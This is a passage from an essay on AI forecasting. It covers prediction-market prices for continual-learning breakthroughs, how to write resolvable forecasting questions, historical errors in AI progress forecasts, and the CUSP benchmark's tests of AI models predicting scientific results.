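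The longer-range price is harder to explain. AI Digest also listed a 78% chance of a major breakthrough by December 2027. If 2026 ends without one, the two prices imply that the chance of one during 2027 is

(0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 73%

The arrival rate would have to rise from about 0.36 a year in the second half of 2026 to 1.3 a year in 2027. More likely, the two questions set different standards or had too few traders to correct the prices, though traders may have known of promising research. Only 12 people had bet on the Manifold question by October.

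The 78% is also far higher than the history of the problem suggests. If we count from 1989, when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, Lindy's law gives about a 4% chance of a solution within 18 months. Anyone who accepts the market price must believe that the recent surge in effort has completely changed the search, or that traders will accept much less than a full solution.

### Why a breakthrough is hard to confirm

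A company may find the missing idea and keep it secret. The Manifold question requires publicly accessible models that use the breakthrough. If a company made the discovery in 2026 but didn't release a model using it until 2027, people who had correctly predicted the discovery would lose their bets.

Progress may also be gradual. Suppose an agent achieves 25% of the improvement that experience could bring, and three later releases raise this to 40%, 55% and 70%. None of these releases would look like a breakthrough, but after the last one few people would call continual learning an unsolved problem.

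Even a sudden advance may look minor at first, as the transformer did in 2017. Waiting ten years to judge its importance would avoid that mistake, but by then the forecast would be useless to anyone planning for AI.

### A vague question and a measurable one

The Manifold question requires the breakthrough to be "major and conceptual" and widely accepted as legitimate. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether either condition is met. A similar entry in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* requires a model to remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human". When one trader pointed to a benchmark as evidence, another asked what score would count, because the rules did not specify one.

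Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* is much more precise. The LMArena leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer. The question resolves yes only if a top-ten model has a public version that updates its weights automatically during or after use, with each update building on earlier ones. Traders gave this a 57% chance in May 2026.

| | Vague question | Measurable question |
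|---|---|---|
| Much better learning from context | Could count | Does not count |
| Small weight updates that remember a user's tastes | Probably does not count | Could count |
| A secret breakthrough | Does not count | Does not count |

The measurable question is easier to settle but may not measure what matters for superintelligence. A company could meet its terms with a minor product feature, and the answer could be no even if notes and long contexts turned out to be enough for superintelligence.

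Making the question precise also took several attempts. An earlier version on Manifold had three conditions and stood at 38%. Its creator then realised that Google already let customers fine-tune a Gemini model on their own data, and added conditions to exclude this. Extra conditions can only make a yes less likely, so the later rise to 57% must have had another cause, such as new research or different traders. The title of a companion market, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, didn't match its rules, which still gave the 2028 deadline, so traders may not all have been betting on the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bettors who predict well but lose on technicalities like these.

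A better question would specify a result and a test. It could ask whether, before 2029, a publicly available AI that has spent 500 hours in one job will make at most half as many errors on new tasks as a fresh copy with the same written instructions. A named independent tester would choose the jobs in advance. The AI would be allowed to store what it learned in its weights or in notes, so the question would measure the ability that matters for replacing an experienced worker. It would still miss secret research, because it covers only publicly available AI.

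A forecasting question about a paradigm shift has to name the new paradigm. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027* asks whether a diffusion language model, which typically refines many words at once instead of writing them one at a time, will lead the LMArena ranking. The answer is easy to check, but a no would not show whether some other paradigm had succeeded.

People's judgment can also settle a forecasting question. The answer to LEAP's AGI question depends on what a majority of its panel thinks, and the answer to a question from an earlier tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. This approach can work for a concept that is hard to define, but it requires forecasters to predict opinions as well as technology.

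In November 2025, a reader pointed out a major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose a respondent was certain that 30% of panellists would choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate". Her answer would have been reported as a 30% chance of rapid progress, even though she was sure that most of the panel would choose "moderate". The institute corrected the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

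### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

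A larger tournament in 2022 had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to make predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and pandemics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with outcomes for the 38 questions, out of 172, that it could settle. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

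| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes in the table were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the rapid improvement of language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. A year after the gold-level result, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

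Forecasters did much better in 2025, when 421 people predicted AI progress for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
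| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts show no large bias in either direction. These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those who did were no more accurate than the rest. The survey also covered only one year, during which developers could keep scaling up existing reasoning models, so it did not test whether forecasters could predict a new idea.

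Experts may have underestimated the pace of AI progress again. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Faisal reports that by November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the experts thought success equally likely in every year, they gave it less than a 10% chance of coming by then, though one early success does not refute a 60% forecast.

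### Forecasts that were too fast

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which they still cannot. AAAI attributes several "winters", periods when AI lost support, to promises that researchers could not keep.

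Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Waymo's driverless taxis show that the technology was possible, but it took much longer than its promoters expected.

It is tempting to conclude that people underestimate progress on measurable tests and overestimate progress towards broad goals. The wider record does not support this:

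| | Too slow | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | MATH, Olympiad gold, AI revenue | Chess champion, green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Broad goal | Chatbots that can discuss almost anything | Human-level AI, self-driving cars |

In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, 32 times the actual amount. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that in 2021, AI like ChatGPT seemed decades away.

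Two other differences explain the errors better. One is how quickly developers can try again. A company can test a new training method on mathematics problems within days, but a carbon capture plant takes years to plan and build. The other is how reliable the result has to be. A model that solves half the problems in MATH is a great advance, but a self-driving car that handles 99.9% of miles alone still needs help once every 1,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash only about once every 500,000 miles. To match them, the car would need to become roughly 500 times as reliable, which would raise the share of miles it handles alone by less than 0.1 percentage points.

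By these standards, the first convincing demonstration of continual learning could come surprisingly early, since researchers can test many ideas in software. An AI that a hospital trusts to learn on the job for years could take longer, because it would need the kind of reliability that self-driving cars were delayed in reaching.

Choosing examples by hand also exaggerates forecasters' errors, because people remember the worst ones. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because its organisers fixed the questions in advance. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

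### How well AI predicts scientific advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well AI models forecast research. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most come from articles in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from widely shared AI papers. A language model turned summaries of the events into questions, a second model checked them, and people reviewed a sample.

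One event was a study in mice of drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. The study found a type that strengthened painkilling without worsening the effects of fentanyl on breathing and the heart. CUSP asks about such an event in four ways:

- Will a study show this by December 2025? OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered no, which was wrong. It also answered yes to an altered version in which the drug did not strengthen painkilling.
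- Which of four methods will work? GPT-5.4 chose the wrong one.
- How could researchers solve the problem? GPT-5.4 proposed a complicated system for designing drugs.
- When will the result appear? GPT-5.4 guessed November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025.

On all events after their training data ended, the six models answered 45% to 53% of yes-or-no questions correctly, about as well as guessing. They did far better at choosing the method from a list. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did less well without a list, scoring 5.0 out of 10 for its own proposals and 3.3 for how well they matched what the scientists did.

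Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising how an advance might happen than at predicting whether it will. The results for methods support the claim that models can recognise how an advance might happen, but the models chose from a list of four options, which is much more help than a real forecaster gets.

The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret because models did about equally badly on events from before and after the end of their training data. GPT-5.4 got 50.3% of the earlier ones right and 49.1% of the later ones. If the questions mainly tested foresight, models should have done better on the earlier events. The questions may instead test whether a model can tell a published finding from a close variation on it. It is also uncertain whether the variations are false, since a claim missing from one paper may have been established elsewhere.

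GPT-5.4's reasoning about the morphine study relied on the low base rate of such a narrow finding. That is sensible in ordinary circumstances, because most specific results that someone could imagine will not appear by a given month, but every unaltered question in CUSP describes one that did. Wu and colleagues also point out that always answering no would get 57% right, because 57% of the questions are altered versions. On their main score, which corrects for a tendency to say yes or no, always answering no should get only about 50%.

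People did better in a smaller comparison on 100 AI advances. Given the same background material, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while the older model GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. The questions therefore contain some useful clues. However, they took part after many of the results were public. Wu and colleagues told participants to skip any event they recognised, but some may have half-remembered one.

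CUSP measures AI forecasters, so its results do not show how well human experts predict breakthroughs. AI systems also appear to do much better on tests of general news and economic questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Even if Good Judgment is right, the best systems are good at some kinds of forecasting, and they may not do as poorly on CUSP as older models did.

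### Why the predicted dates were too late

Every model in CUSP predicted dates that were too late on average. GPT-5.4 was late by 9.5 months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.6 and GPT-4o by almost 36. The selection of events could produce much of this error, so the results may not be good evidence that forecasters underestimate progress.

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 considers 100 possible discoveries. Each is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, so she correctly gives each a median date at the start of 2030. Ten of them arrive in 2025. A researcher who builds a test from published papers at the end of that year can include only those ten, and her forecast for each will seem about four and a half years too late. The test leaves out the other 90, some of which will arrive after 2030, later than her median date.

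CUSP has this problem because all its dated events had happened by March 2026. It can show that a prediction of 2029 was years too late, but it leaves out events that have not happened yet, which models may have predicted years too early. Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the mean date of the events, which a real forecaster would not know in advance, beat every model. The events used to test GPT-5.4 all fell within about seven months, so this guess could never be far wrong.

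In one example, Wu and colleagues asked the models about a future result. The best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, sooner than any of the forecasting models had predicted. This is better evidence that the models' forecasts were too slow, but it is a single case, and it could be reported as this kind of mistake only because the score had already reached 83%.

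To test forecast dates fairly, researchers would set a list of possible advances at the start, collect forecasts for each, and track every item until it happened or a distant deadline passed. The 2022 tournament comes closer to this, and some of its forecasts were too early while others were too late.

### How to adjust a forecast

For software benchmarks over the next year or two, the record justifies moving an estimate earlier if it implies much slower progress than the current trend and the forecaster has no specific reason to expect a slowdown. LEAP's eight-hour forecast is a good candidate for this correction. Forecasts that already follow the trend do not need it, since the 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right.

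The record does not justify moving every forecast of AGI or superintelligence earlier. Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus estimate for general AI fell from 2049 to 2033, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Anyone who expected it to keep falling would have been wrong, because the estimate was still May 2033 in December 2025, according to Manifold. The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

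A forecaster also cannot find the right answer by copying whoever has been most accurate so far. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was not significantly related to their views on long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so no one's calibration on them can be checked. They recommend using forecasts to prepare for several scenarios instead of relying on one date.

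For missing breakthroughs, the record mainly supports wider ranges. When the median answer to a survey can move 13 years between one survey and the next, a forecaster should not be confident of a date to within a few years. Suppose she has been using an arrival rate of 0.1 a year for a missing idea. To widen the range, she could treat rates of 0.03 and 0.3 as equally likely:

| | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 0.03 or 0.3 |
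|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 18% | 25% |
| Even chance within | 7 years | 6 years |
| Chance of still waiting after 30 years | 5% | 20% |

The middle of the forecast hardly moves, but the chance of a very long wait quadruples and the chance of an early breakthrough also rises. Someone who keeps a single rate because it seems cautious would therefore underestimate both.
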